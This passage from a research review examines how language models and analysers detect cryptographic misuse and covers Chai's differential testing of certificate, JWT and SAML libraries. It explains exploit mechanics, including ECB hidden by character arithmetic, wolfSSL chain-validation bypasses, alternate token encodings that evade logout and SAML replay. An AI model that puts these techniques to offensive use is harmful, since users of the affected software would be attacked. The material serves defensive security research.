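Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, found a similarly small benefit with newer models and C and C++ code. They wrote an analyser that listed the checks protecting each risky operation in a function, and gave its correct notes to two versions of a DeepSeek model. Accuracy rose by 2 percentage points, which could be chance. But the notes only described the function in the prompt, so everything in them could already be found there. When Li and colleagues instead gave coding agents a list of memory functions from across a project, recall for memory leaks rose by 16 to 22 points. Program analysis seems to help most when it supplies information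 the model would not otherwise have found.

Giving a model incorrect facts can hurt detection more than correct facts help it. When Liu and Gao inserted false assurances that a missing check was present, one DeepSeek model's detection of real flaws fell from 75% to 64%, and some other models lost up to 19 points. False warnings never significantly reduced accuracy, apparently because the models looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. For a hybrid detector of cryptographic misuse, a mistaken note that a salt is random would therefore be more dangerous than a mistaken note that it is constant. Asking the model to verify each note in a separate query recovered 12 points for one model, but the gain for a second model was smaller and could have been due to chance.

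Specific rules have also helped outside cryptography. *ZeroFalse* (2025) used language models to filter alerts from CodeQL and got the most reliable results from reasoning models with instructions written for each type of flaw. Larger models or longer inputs did not always improve the results. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which reviews this work, notes that such instructions made some models perform worse.

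The choice of model mattered more than anything in the prompt. With the full set of rules and facts, GPT-3.5 scored 70.06% and Llama 3 scored 42.65%, both below GPT-4o-mini without either. Llama 3 found 17 of 24 flaws in keys and random numbers but only 5 of 48 in the choice of algorithm, where the name of a weak cipher or hash is often visible in the code. Llama 3 had probably learned that MD5 is weak, so the prompt may have suited GPT-4o-mini better. GPT-3.5 did much better on Java programs when Firouzi and colleagues wrote the prompts for it.

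### Precision when misuse is rare

About 15% of the PyCryptoBench files that Cho and colleagues used are flawed. As in the Spark example, precision would fall in a project where flaws are rarer. If p is the share of files that are flawed, r the recall, and f the share of safe files that trigger a false alarm:

precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

On PyCryptoBench, CRYPTBARA had a recall of 97.9% (94/96) and a false-alarm rate of 1.3% (7/540). At those rates, in a project with 1,000 files, 5% of them flawed, it would find about 49 of the 50 flawed files and raise about 12 false alarms, for a precision of 80%. If only 1% were flawed, it would find about 10 flawed files and raise about 13 false alarms, for a precision of 43%.

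The false-alarm rate on the real files was much higher, at 3 in 21, or 14%. The table shows what each set of error rates implies:

| Share of files flawed | Precision, PyCryptoBench error rates | Precision, real-file error rates |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95% | 59% |
| 5% | 80% | 23% |
| 1% | 43% | 5% |

The last column is very uncertain because three false alarms in 21 files are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 5% to 35%. Even at 5%, precision would be only about 46% if one file in twenty were flawed. False alarms also limit precision in general-purpose detection. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026), which argues for specialised security models, measured false-alarm rates of 15% to 46% for leading models that judged single functions. If one function in twenty were flawed, a detector with a 15% false-alarm rate would have a precision of 26%, even with perfect recall.

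The best prompt can also depend on how common misuse is. GPT-4o-mini raised one false alarm with the code alone and seven with the full prompt, which adds the rules. If 5% of files were flawed, the full prompt would still have the higher F1 score, 88% against 83%. At 1%, the code alone would score higher, 76% against 60%. These figures are based on very few false alarms, but they show why a ranking from a benchmark with many flawed files may not hold in an ordinary project.

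Rates of misuse in real software vary widely and depend on what the researcher counts. *MCP Does Not Stand for Misuse Cryptography Protocol* (2025) studied 9,403 servers that connect language models to outside tools and reported misuse in 19.7% of those that used cryptography. That figure is a share of programs, and the share of their files that contain misuse is probably much lower. In Spark, at most 1.3% of files contain a labelled misuse.

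CRYPTBARA first selects files by their cryptographic calls, which raises the share that are flawed and so should improve precision as well as save time. On a laptop, the tool took 56 seconds per file, including 41 seconds of program analysis, and the files averaged 54 lines. At that speed, 2,000 files would take 31 hours.

### Knowledge from training and from a library

Baek and colleagues trained a model to detect misuse instead of writing rules for it. Their 2024 tool, CryptoLLM, extracts the slice of code relevant to a cryptographic call and passes it to CodeT5, a small code model fine-tuned for this task. On real Android apps, CryptoLLM reached an F1 score of 89.8%, compared with 64.5% for CryptoGuard. Some of that gap arose because CryptoLLM analysed every app within the 20-minute limit per app, while the other tools failed on a significant proportion.

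CryptoLLM's score fell to 74.9% on code that the researchers had altered, then rose to 98.8% after they retrained it on more examples. Retraining is easier than writing a new rule for every variation, but the initial drop suggests that the model had partly learned what misuse usually looks like. Even after retraining, it may not recognise a new kind of alteration.

*CryptoScope* describes a detector that uses a library of more than 12,000 short texts from books, research abstracts, expert blogs, solutions to security puzzles, and questions and answers about cryptography. A language model first summarises the code and checks it against a description of the algorithm's standard, if there is one. The system then retrieves the texts most similar to the summary and to the model's first analysis, and the model examines the code again with these texts in the prompt.

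The detector mainly targets logic flaws, which are errors in how a programmer implements an algorithm or protocol. For example, a password generator might take a random byte, which has 256 possible values, and use the remainder after dividing by 62 to pick one of 62 characters. Since 256 is 4 × 62 + 8, eight of the characters are each produced by five byte values and the rest by only four. Two of the nine flaws the detector found in open-source projects were of this kind. Others were ordinary misuse, such as ECB mode and a low iteration count.

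On the 92 test cases, DeepSeek-V3's score for reasoning quality rose from 80.7 to 90.1 out of 100, and that of GLM-4-Flash, a weaker model, rose from 53.9 to 69.4. Removing the retrieved texts lowered DeepSeek-V3's score by about 5 points and GLM-4-Flash's by 13. Removing the guided reasoning lowered them by 7 and 4 points, respectively. The weaker model thus depended more on the retrieved texts, as one would expect if the stronger model's training had already covered much of their content.

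These scores can't be compared with CRYPTBARA's F1. Another language model judged the answers, and the test doesn't measure false alarms because every test case is a sample of flawed code. The library and the test both draw on puzzles from major security competitions, and the paper describes no check for overlap. If the library contained the solution to a test puzzle, the system could have looked up the answer.

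### Leaked keys and passwords

Hard-coded keys have the largest labelled collections of any kind of misuse, because many companies scan their code for leaked secrets of all sorts. The usual scanners search for text patterns, such as the prefix of a payment company's keys, so they also flag many harmless strings, including placeholders in documentation.

Rahman, Wahab and colleagues (2025), in *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models*, kept the pattern search and added a language model to check its results. They used a public collection of 97,479 candidates that 761 patterns had matched in 818 projects. People had confirmed 15,084 of these as secrets. The researchers gave the model each candidate with 200 characters of surrounding code. Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a single graphics card, scored 41% without examples or further training. It scored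 79% with several examples in the prompt, and 98.5% after training on 24,000 labelled candidates. GPT-4o reached 94% with examples alone.

Most of the small model's gain here came from training, since the surrounding code was the same throughout. Secrets made up half of the test set but only about 15% of the original candidates. The trained model raised 4 false alarms on 1,500 harmless strings, so its precision would remain about 98% at the 15% rate, while GPT-4o's would fall from 93% to about 72%. A modest difference on a balanced test can therefore mean many more alerts for a developer to read.

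The 98.5% may still be too high because Rahman and colleagues drew the training and test cases at random from one pool, so strings from the same project could appear in both. They also measured recall only on secrets that matched one of the patterns. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) describes places such searches do not cover, including instructions in ordinary language for AI agents.

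Definitions of a secret differ here too. Rahman and colleagues count their model as correct for ignoring a login function that accepts the user name "user123" and the password "password". Those strings are too simple to look like leaked secrets, but if the function protected a real system, anyone who read the code could log in.

*Detecting Hard-Coded Credentials in Software Repositories via LLMs* (Biringa and Kul, 2025) reported an average F1 score of 97.3% for a classifier built on GPT-2, against 85.8% for the best existing scanner, CredSweeper. The comparison seems unfair because the scanners had to find the credentials among more than 19 million lines of text and code, while the classifier sorts credentials into eight types and has no category for strings that are not credentials.

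Tests on ordinary code show how much that search matters. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (2026) ran three pattern-based scanners on 292,527 lines from four open-source projects. The scanner with the worst precision on constructed examples raised the fewest alerts on this code, but all ten were false. Six came from a template for a database address in the documentation. *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* found that small language models without special training often reported a hard-coded secret where the program used dotenv, a common way to keep secrets out of the code by loading them from a separate file.

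### Leaving the verdict to the analyser

A model can also filter the warnings of an existing analyser. *Beyond Benchmarks* describes a filter that gives the open model Qwen 2.5 32B a warning and a slice of the relevant code. In a sample from real C and C++ projects, the model dismissed 37 of 43 warnings that experts had judged false. However, it may also dismiss real flaws.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) measured this danger on 200 warnings about Android drivers, 40 of which were confirmed bugs. When language models decided which warnings to dismiss, they dismissed 11 to 18 of the bugs. The researchers then had the models write a small test program for each warning to supply the missing context, and a static analyser made the decision. This removed 78 to 102 of the 160 false alarms and none of the bugs. Overall accuracy was 2 to 5.5 points lower than when the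 models decided, because the models had removed more false alarms.

None of those warnings concerned cryptography, and the method would suit only some kinds of misuse. An analyser could check a model's account of where a key or an iteration count comes from, but not its account of what a random number is for.

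## Scans of live projects and how maintainers responded

Most live projects have no list of known misuses to check a detector's reports against, so researchers usually send the reports to the projects' maintainers. Maintainers know what the code is for, but they may agree with a report without knowing whether an attacker could exploit the misuse.

Findings fall into three grades. A rule violation is code that breaks a published rule, such as a call that selects ECB mode. An accepted weakness is a violation that a maintainer agrees is a fault. A demonstrated vulnerability is a flaw that someone has shown an attacker can use. For example, Egele and colleagues decrypted a mobile game's traffic with a key from its code.

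Most published counts are of rule violations. Wickert and colleagues ran CogniCrypt on 936 Java projects written mainly by professionals. Of the 210 that used cryptography, 185 broke at least one rule, for a total of 2,695 violations. The researchers read a random sample of 157 violations and found that a quarter of those involving Java's hash class were irrelevant to security.

They also graded each kind of flaw by how easily an attacker could exploit it and how much the attacker would gain. Hard-coded keys and missing certificate checks rank high, ECB mode and fixed salts medium, and old ciphers and low iteration counts low. On this scale, 43% of the violations were high severity. But the grade doesn't depend on where the flaw is, so a hard-coded key in a test file ranks as high as one that protects customer records.

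### GPT-4 on popular Java and Python projects

After their benchmark tests, Xia and colleagues scanned popular projects on GitHub. They started with the 200 Java projects with the most stars (users' bookmarks) and the 895 Python projects from the earlier LICMA study. They left out tutorials, attack toolkits, tools meant only for local use, and experiments such as Chaos, which automatically merges every public contribution. This left 86 Java files and 89 Python files that used cryptography.

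GPT-4 read these files with the category prompt and the self-check, and reported 37 misuses in Java and 38 in Python. The researchers checked the reports by hand and rejected one in Java and nine in Python. By their own judgement, GPT-4's precision was 97% on Java and 76% on Python. Its recall is unknown because the files had no labels.

Maintainers later denied three more reports, bringing the total to 13 errors. Seven of these flagged old algorithms that were adequate for their purpose. SHA-1, for example, is unsafe for digital signatures but still acceptable in some padding schemes. Two concerned test code, and in another two GPT-4 reported a setting as unsafe although the value came from a configuration the model had no access to.

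The researchers sent the remaining reports through GitHub's security advisories, or as ordinary issues if a project did not accept them. The table combines both languages.

| Flaw | Reported | Accepted | Denied | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken algorithm, such as DES | 22 | 16 | 2 | 4 |
| Weak settings, such as few iterations or a fixed salt | 27 | 18 | 1 | 8 |
| Hard-coded credentials | 7 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
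| Weak randomness | 6 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Connection can fall back to a weaker algorithm | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 66 | 46 | 3 | 17 |

All seven hard-coded credentials were in Java projects. The paper's total number of misuses is 63 in the abstract and 66 in the table, while subtracting the ten rejected reports from the original 75 leaves 65. These differences are too small to change any conclusion.

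*Usability Study*, a page on the study's website, counts 47 misuses that developers recognised. It reports that the static analysers found five of them, three by CryptoGuard in the Java projects and two by LICMA in the Python projects. This is good evidence that GPT-4 can find misuses that those two tools miss. It doesn't show which detector is better overall, because all 47 misuses were ones GPT-4 had found, so the comparison leaves out any that the other tools would have caught and GPT-4 missed.

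### What the acceptance rates measure

Xia and colleagues report that developers accepted 100% of the Java reports and 87% of the Python ones, and contrast this with about 30% for static analysers in Zhang and colleagues' study. The two studies calculated their rates differently. Xia and colleagues left out the 17 reports that nobody answered, while Zhang and colleagues counted unanswered reports as not accepted. The next table treats both studies' reports the same way.

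| Outcome | GPT-4's reports | Analysers' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Developers agreed, of reports answered | 46 of 49 (94%) | 17 of 47 (36%) |
| Developers agreed, of all reports sent | 46 of 66 (70%) | 17 of 57 (30%) |
| Developers had made the change, of all reports sent | 6 of 66 (9%) | 9 of 57 (16%) |

GPT-4's reports still have a large lead in the share developers agreed with, but not in the share they fixed. Developers were working on another 23 of GPT-4's reports when the paper appeared, and fixing all of them would raise the share fixed to 44%. Both groups of researchers removed false alarms before contacting anyone, so these figures don't measure raw output.

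Much of the remaining gap may come from the choice of flaws. Zhang and colleagues selected at most seven reports for each Java class, so more than a third of their sample concerned hashes, key stores and random numbers. Developers agreed with only one of those 21 reports. They agreed with 9 of the 12 reports about ciphers and password-based encryption settings (75%), and with 34 of GPT-4's 49 reports in the two closest categories (69%). The categories do not match exactly and the numbers are small, but developers seem to have agreed with both kinds of tool about equally often when the flaws were similar.

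Hard-coded secrets are an exception. Developers accepted six of GPT-4's seven reports about them, but none of the 11 analyser reports about constant keys and key-store passwords. Ten of the rejected reports concerned outdated files or test code, which often contains constant keys. GPT-4 may have recognised and ignored such code, or the researchers may have chosen projects and files that contained less of it.

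The way a person presents a report also affects the reply. GPT-4 flagged 1,024-bit keys for the signature algorithm DSA in Twisted, a networking library for Python. Twisted's developers at first defended the key size, but they changed their minds when the researchers showed them guidelines from NIST, the US standards agency, that rule it out.

A high acceptance rate among maintainers does not mean the flaws were severe, either. Three-quarters of GPT-4's reports fall into the first two categories in the table of flaws, where the typical examples are old ciphers, low iteration counts and fixed salts. Wickert and colleagues grade these as low or medium severity.

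### CRYPTBARA's detections

Cho and colleagues ran CRYPTBARA, their hybrid detector, on Python projects with more than 5,000 stars. It reported 172 possible misuses in 34 projects. The researchers reviewed these by hand and sent maintainers the 22 they considered potentially exploitable. By August 2025, maintainers had patched four and were discussing 11. They judged the other seven low-risk and did not plan to change them.

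The abstract says that maintainers confirmed all 22. This overstates the result, because the 11 cases under discussion could still end in disagreement. Cho and colleagues also don't say how many of the 150 unreported detections were false and how many were real but minor, so the scan gives no precision figure. Some of the 150 may have been uses of CBC mode. The paper lists CBC among the insecure modes it found, but a program can use it safely if it chooses the initialization vector at random and adds a check against tampering.

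One of the four patches was in DB-GPT, a framework for building data applications with language models. DB-GPT derived keys from passwords with 100,000 rounds of hashing, and its developers raised this to 800,000, so each guess at a password now takes eight times as much computation. The patch improves security only when an attacker has obtained something to test guesses against, and a strong password would have been safe without it.

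Another case looks worse than the paper suggests. The maintainers had acknowledged it but not yet patched it, so the researchers withheld the project's name. Slightly shortened, the code is:

```python
class LabelEncryptor:
    def __init__(self, user_id):
        key = hashlib.sha1(user_id.encode()).digest()[:16]
        self.iv = hashlib.sha256(key).digest()[:16]
        self.key = key

    def encrypt(self, msg):
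        cipher = AES.new(self.key, AES.MODE_CBC, self.iv)
        return cipher.encrypt(pad(msg.encode()))
```

Cho and colleagues discuss the initialization vector, which is always the same for a given user. A more serious flaw is that the program makes the key from the user's ID alone. Anyone who knows the ID can hash it, keep the first 16 bytes, and decrypt everything. Unless the IDs are secret, a maintainer who fixed only the fault described in the paper, by making the initialization vector random, would have left the data unprotected.

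The scan also gives a rough idea of how much work unfiltered reports would cause. If Cho and colleagues had forwarded all 172 detections, each project would have received about five on average, and maintainers would have read 43 reports for every patch made so far. The researchers sorted the detections themselves, but anyone who forwards a model's output without checking it leaves that work to the maintainers, many of whom have no security team. Neither research group measured how much time maintainers spent answering its reports.

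The two scans used GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o-mini, which have since been replaced by much stronger models. No one appears to have published a similar breakdown of maintainers' replies for a scan with a 2026 model. Newer models would probably raise fewer false alarms, but the maintainers' reasons for leaving a flaw in place have little to do with which model found it.

### Why accepted flaws stay in the code

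Developers accepted 46 reports from GPT-4 but planned no fix for 17 of them. In 11 cases they feared that a change would break something for existing users. In the other six they said that a safer algorithm would make the program slower.

Compatibility is hard in cryptography because both sides of an exchange must use the same settings. If a program derives its key from a password with 1,000 rounds of hashing and a developer raises the count to 600,000, the same password yields a different key, and the new version can't open files the old one encrypted. The developer has to store the count with each file, or keep the old method for reading and use the new one for writing. Apache Druid's maintainers fixed a weakness in how the program generated keys, then reverted the fix because users demanded it.

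The developers of a commercial VPN product with more than 30,000 stars agreed that it used an initialization vector that was not random, but they prioritized performance. The risk depends on the encryption mode, which Xia and colleagues do not name. In GCM, a simple counter is safe and fast as long as it never repeats under the same key, but in CBC, an attacker who can predict the vector may be able to test guesses about a message.

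Developers also disagree with researchers about whether an attacker could use a flaw. When Zhang and colleagues reported a short RSA key, one project's maintainers replied that they "were unable to identify any security impact" and asked for a report that demonstrated an attack. The request is reasonable for people with limited time, but factoring an RSA key could take far more work than replacing it.

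Whether a line of code is exploitable can depend on the program that contains it. As Wickert and colleagues point out, the padding attack on CBC needs a program that responds to the attacker's messages, so it does not work on a file stored on disk. A rule that forbids CBC with this padding everywhere will therefore produce some reports that a maintainer can correctly call unexploitable.

Some code becomes flawed because the rules change after it is written. In 2019 the search engine Elasticsearch had code to handle versions of TLS that were already obsolete. The internet's standards body retired TLS 1.0 in March 2021, but the project did not add it to that code until Xia and colleagues reported the omission. Maintainers told them that keeping up with such changes was a burden. The researchers also found that the remote-login program OpenSSH still used some outdated configurations, which other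 software had copied from it.

Researchers sometimes call a report an effective false positive if the developer will not act on it, even if the tool applied its rule correctly. Wickert and colleagues use the term for harmless uses of MD5 and for flaws that a program must have to follow a broken standard. By this definition, the report of the weakness in Druid became an effective false positive when the maintainers reverted the fix, although the keys were as weak as before.

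### Misuse that benchmarks leave out

Benchmarks mostly contain code that looks like an honest mistake. To find other forms, Olaiya and Nadkarni collected 140,431 calls from Android apps, most of which control or connect to household devices. They scored each call's complexity as S = tanh(log d). For a call that selects a cipher, d is the number of arguments, so a call with one plain argument scores 0, as two-thirds of the cipher calls did. They sampled calls at every level of complexity to avoid missing rare forms, and sorted the 5,704 calls they read into 96 patterns.

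Certificate checks were often empty or useless. Of 21,682 methods that should have verified a server's certificate, 7,417 contained no code and so accepted any certificate. Another 1,632 checked whether the certificate had expired, and 62.5% of those checked nothing else. An attacker can easily fake a certificate with a future expiry date. Other methods wrote the certificate to a log and returned, or called a second method that was empty. A detector that looks only for empty methods would miss all of these.

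Some code seems to have been written to deceive a reader. This example, laid out here in steps, shows the name of a recommended mode:

```java
String shown = "AES/GCM/NoPadding";
Cipher.getInstance("AES/"
    + (char) (shown.charAt(4) - 2)     // G becomes E
    + shown.charAt(5)                  // C stays C
    + (char) (shown.charAt(6) - 11)    // M becomes B
    + "/NoPadding");
```

Olaiya and Nadkarni counted 858 instances of this pattern, which makes the program run in ECB mode. So many copies of such an odd trick probably come from a few shared libraries rather than from hundreds of programmers who each thought of it. In another 15 cases, the app stored the name of the unsafe mode encrypted or otherwise disguised. One of these apps decrypted the name with AES in GCM mode, so a reviewer would see a sound cipher and might not realise that its output selected ECB.

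The letter arithmetic is hard to explain as an accident, since typing "ECB" would have been easier. The motive is less clear, but Olaiya and Nadkarni suggest that contractors may want to get past a company's quality checks, or that developers may prefer ECB because it is faster. They reported misuses to the developers of 241 apps, and reported 161 apps with highly evasive code to Google as possible backdoors. Google Play had already removed some of them. The researchers did not test whether an attacker could exploit any of the flaws, so these are rule violations with signs of intent, not confirmed backdoors.

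Evasive code is a different problem for a language model than the comment in Meecrowave, which was accurate about why the key was there. A model that relies on familiar names could see "GCM" and approve the call, but working through the arithmetic would reveal ECB. The models from 2023 already solved several similar puzzles in the MASC programs. An encrypted name is harder because a model can't reliably decrypt AES by reading. It would have to extract the key from the app and run the decryption.

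A newer kind of misuse may arise only when a language model combines separate functions. *MCP Does Not Stand for Misuse Cryptography Protocol*, the study of servers that offer tools to language models, gives the example of a server with two functions that don't call each other. The first makes a key by cutting a password to length, and the second encrypts data with whatever key it receives. If a user asks for a file to be encrypted with a password, the model may pass the first function's key to the second and produce encryption that an attacker can break by guessing passwords.

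The detector in that study therefore looks for functions that a model could combine, as well as functions that call each other. This can reveal flaws that an ordinary analyser would miss, but it can also flag combinations that no user would ever request. The study's other cases don't depend on guessing what a model might combine. Some servers contained hard-coded keys for paid language model services, which anyone who read the code could use at the owner's expense. Another server used MD5 to make login tokens in a way that let attackers bypass a software release system's controls.

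## Agents that search cryptographic libraries and the applications built on them

Some of the maintainers who rejected reports of misuse had asked to see a working attack. An agent can try to build one by running the program, which works well for errors that make the program fail visibly. If a C program writes past the end of an array, for example, the tool AddressSanitizer stops it and reports the faulty access. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that all 112 bugs they had sent to Firefox's developers proved real, and they credit such tools for this.

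A program doesn't crash when it accepts a forged certificate. A tool can detect the failure only if it can determine that the program should have refused the certificate, which depends on the standard and the program's purpose. Carlini and colleagues, who work at the AI company Anthropic, acknowledge that their nearly perfect check doesn't work for this kind of logic error. A model can generate arguments that the behaviour is wrong, but an expert then has to evaluate each one.

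### Disagreement as a signal

*Chai* (Villa, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the University of California, Berkeley, that gives the same input to many libraries that implement the same standard. It looks for cases where some libraries accept the input and others reject it, rather than for crashes. This method, called differential testing, dates from 1998. Chai applies it to 13 libraries that check X.509 certificates, 23 that check JSON Web Tokens (JWTs, the signed strings that many websites issue at login), and 11 that check SAML messages, which one site uses to vouch for a user's identity to another.

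Suppose four libraries judge three certificates:

| Certificate | Library A | Library B | Library C | Library D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Expired | rejects | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| Altered after signing | accepts | rejects | rejects | rejects |

The last row suggests a fault in library A, even though no one gave the system the correct answer. A two-against-two split would be less informative, because either side could be wrong or the standard could permit both answers.

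Differential testing can't find a mistake that every library shares. It also needs a standard input and a verdict to compare, so it would not find a hard-coded key or a predictable random number generator. Its scope is therefore much narrower than CryptoGuard's or GPT-4's in the earlier tests. Some of its findings are also not misuse in the strict sense. If a library wrongly accepts a forged certificate, an application can call the library correctly and still be unprotected. Villa and colleagues use "cryptographic misuse" for both these library faults and mistakes in applications.

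### One search, step by step

Chai starts from a valid certificate, token or message and confirms that the libraries agree on it. An agent then proposes a list of changes from a fixed catalogue, such as reordering parts of a message or editing what a signature covers. A conventional program, the builder, makes these changes and handles the encoding and signing, so the agent can concentrate on which behaviour to test. The same list of changes always produces the same bytes, so a researcher can repeat any result.

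Each library processes those bytes through a small script that records whether the library accepted them, the reason for any rejection, and whose identity it read from them. The agent uses these results, its earlier attempts and a collection of past vulnerabilities to choose the next changes. Earlier tools needed a hand-written description of each message format to generate useful inputs. Chai instead relies on the model's knowledge of the protocol, though its developers still had to write a builder and connect the libraries for each standard.

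Agents that run in parallel tend to try the same well-known attacks. To prevent this, Chai divides the search into groups, each of which pairs a goal, such as confusing the signature check, with one type of change. An agent must reserve a group before working on it. Chai chooses the next group with a rule called UCB1, whose standard form is:

score = average yield + √(2 ln N / n)

N is the number of reservations so far, and n is the number for the group being scored. When N is 100, a group tried 20 times with an average yield of 0.30 scores 0.30 + 0.68 = 0.98. A group tried 4 times with an average yield of 0.05 scores 0.05 + 1.52 = 1.57, so it goes next. If further tries produce nothing, its score drops and Chai returns to the more productive group. Only new behaviour counts towards the yield, so an agent gains nothing by repeating an old result.

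When the libraries disagree, Chai repeats the test to rule out a random fluctuation and then removes the agent's changes one at a time, which leaves a reviewer with much less to examine. Suppose the agent changed a token's expiry date, added a field and altered the intended recipient. If undoing the first two changes doesn't affect which libraries accept the token and which reject it, Chai drops those changes and keeps the altered recipient.

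Finally, Chai sorts the disagreements into four classes:

| Class | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | An outside attacker without any signing keys can defeat the check |
| Security bug | The library breaks the standard, but an attack needs something more, such as an unusual configuration |
| Ambiguity | The standard leaves room for both behaviours, or the maintainers chose one deliberately |
| No action | The difference has no effect on security |

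A person reviews every report before it goes to a maintainer. The libraries' verdicts prove that they disagree, but Chai still needs a person to decide which library is wrong and whether the disagreement matters.

### What 1,500 certificates revealed

Chai found 147 distinct disagreements from 1,500 certificates and spent $52.50 on models. MLCerts, the best earlier tool in the comparison, found 73 from about 500,000 certificates and cost roughly ten times as much. Chai needed about a three-hundredth of the inputs by Villa and colleagues' own figures, although they say it needed a thousandth.

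A distinct disagreement here is a pattern of acceptance and rejection across the thirteen libraries, so a hundred certificates that split the libraries in the same way count once. There are 2^13 − 2 = 8,190 possible disagreements. The 147 patterns found are not a count of flaws, since one fault can contribute to several patterns and two faults can produce the same one. The paper lists only five X.509 findings that the researchers consider vulnerabilities or security bugs.

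Most of Chai's disagreements were ones that no other tool in the comparison had found:

| Standard | Chai's disagreements | Found only by Chai |
|---|---|---|
| X.509 | 147 | 132 |
| JWT | 50 | 39 |
| SAML | 17 | 12 |

Chai also missed many disagreements. Only 15 of its 147 X.509 patterns appeared in any other tool's results, so it found at most 15 of the 73 that MLCerts found and missed at least 58 (79%). Someone who wanted good coverage would have to run both tools.

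Chai's patterns were often more useful, however. Many came from inputs that only a few libraries accepted, which points to a fault in those libraries. MLCerts' patterns clustered around inputs that about half the libraries accepted, where it is harder to tell which libraries are wrong. Chai also worked with four different models, including the open model Kimi K2.6. No model was best on all three standards, which suggests that the method contributes much of the performance.

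### Two certificate flaws in wolfSSL

The most serious findings were in wolfSSL, a library that secures connections in billions of devices. A server usually presents a chain of certificates. An intermediate authority signed the server's certificate, another authority signed the intermediate's, and so on up to a root that the connecting program already trusts. The program must reject any chain that doesn't reach such a root, because anyone can create a chain of correctly signed certificates.

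One flaw could make wolfSSL trust an intermediate certificate supplied by the other party. To check the signatures in a certificate chain, wolfSSL temporarily added the supplied intermediate certificates to its list of accepted issuers. It should have removed them before deciding whether the chain reached a trusted root, but it identified them by an optional label and could leave one behind.

The other flaw was in the limit on certificate chain length. If wolfSSL reached the limit before finding a trusted root, it returned the result for the last link it had checked, which could be "success". Both flaws had the same effect as leaving out certificate validation, even though the application had requested it.

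The exposure was much narrower than "billions of devices" suggests. According to wolfSSL's record of the cleanup flaw (2026), it affected only versions built with an option for compatibility with OpenSSL, another widely used library, and only applications that called one particular function with intermediates from the other party. The library's normal procedure for secure connections was safe. wolfSSL's record of the length flaw (2026) lists the same restrictions. wolfSSL calls both flaws critical for the affected applications, which could include those that use the function to check signed email or firmware.

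Villa and colleagues confirmed the cleanup flaw by giving the same chains to OpenSSL, which rejected them. wolfSSL's developers reproduced the flaw in about 90 minutes and adapted the researchers' proposed fix. wolfSSL 5.9.2 fixes both flaws, so they count as demonstrated vulnerabilities, accepted and patched by maintainers, under the grades used for live scans.

### The same flaws without differential testing

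Villa and colleagues also asked two coding agents to find a certificate-validation flaw in wolfSSL by examining the code and running their own tests. They ran each agent ten times with no hint, ten times with the name of the faulty file, and ten times with a hint about a commit, a recorded change to the code. The table in their paper gives these results:

| Hint | Agent | Average cost per run | Found length flaw | Found cleanup flaw |
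|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | $2.15 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| None | Codex with GPT-5.5 | $3.83 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| File | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | $6.22 | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| File | Codex with GPT-5.5 | $2.60 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Commit | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | $3.90 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Commit | Codex with GPT-5.5 | $3.22 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

With no hint, Claude Code found the length flaw every time and never found the cleanup flaw, and Codex found neither. The paper's text instead says that Claude Code found the length flaw "unprompted" in seven of ten runs. The table gives that figure for runs in which the prompt named the file. The paper's printed "blind" prompt also names the file, so the text probably describes those runs. If the table's rows are labelled correctly, the hints made Claude Code less successful, which is odd. A hint about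 a commit may have directed it to the wrong code.

The test supports a weaker conclusion than Villa and colleagues draw from it. They call rediscovery by unaided agents unreliable, but one agent found one of the flaws in all ten attempts. The evidence of unreliability is stronger for the cleanup flaw, which Claude Code found once in 30 runs and Codex never found. Even so, zero successes in ten runs is compatible with a true success rate of about 25%.

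The choice of flaws also favours Chai, because the test measures whether other agents can find flaws that Chai had already found. The table would not count a different flaw that another agent discovered in wolfSSL. Xia and colleagues' comparison of GPT-4 with static analysers on live projects had the same bias.

Villa and colleagues put Chai's cost at $1.07 for the cleanup flaw and $2.05 for the length flaw, but nobody could have known in advance which part of the search would succeed, so the full X.509 search, at $52.5, is a better basis for comparison. Ten runs of Claude Code, given the file name, cost a similar amount, about $62, and found both flaws at least once. However, Chai needed no hint about wolfSSL and tested the other 12 libraries for the same money.

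### From an ambiguous library to a vulnerable application

Earlier differential testing usually covered only the libraries, and researchers dismissed disagreements that the standard allowed. Chai uses these disagreements to look for misuse in applications. In 2018, for instance, the library node-jose accepted a JWT signed with a key that was included in the token itself. The standard permits tokens to contain keys, and node-jose left applications to decide which keys to trust. But some applications assumed that any token that passed the check came from someone they trusted. An attacker could sign a token with their own key, put that key in the token, and log in.

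To find similar mistakes, Chai looks up which applications depend on a library, directly or through other packages. Its dependency graph starts from 50,000 important open-source projects. An agent checks each application's configuration and calls to the library for one specific mistake, and tries to demonstrate any problem on an isolated virtual machine. If that works, other agents develop the demonstration into an attack on the whole application, keeping its settings as close to the defaults as possible.

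An agent that already knows of a surprising behaviour in a library has a much easier task than one searching an application for any flaw at all, because it knows what to look for and which assumption would make the behaviour dangerous. It can also find flaws that are not visible in the application's own code because the surprising behaviour is in the library.

One ambiguity was in how a JWT's signature is encoded as text. A 32-byte signature has 256 bits, but the encoding uses 43 characters of 6 bits each, or 258 bits. The last two bits are spare, so four slightly different texts can represent the same signature. Some libraries accept all four, while stricter ones accept only the standard form.

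That choice became dangerous in an open-source system for answering questions from documents. When a user logged out, the system added the token's exact text to a list of cancelled tokens. Another spelling of the same token was not on the list but still passed the signature check. Villa and colleagues confirmed this on a running copy. An attacker must already have a valid token to exploit the flaw, but logging out doesn't reliably end access.

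They traced a similar misunderstanding about SAML in a widely used identity service. A signature shows who issued a login message but not whether someone has used it before. Some libraries record used messages, and others leave this to the application. One of the service's login routes kept no adequate record of its own, so anyone who captured a victim's message could use it repeatedly. The researchers confirmed this on a running copy as well.

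The paper's claim of more than 100 vulnerabilities combines findings at very different stages:

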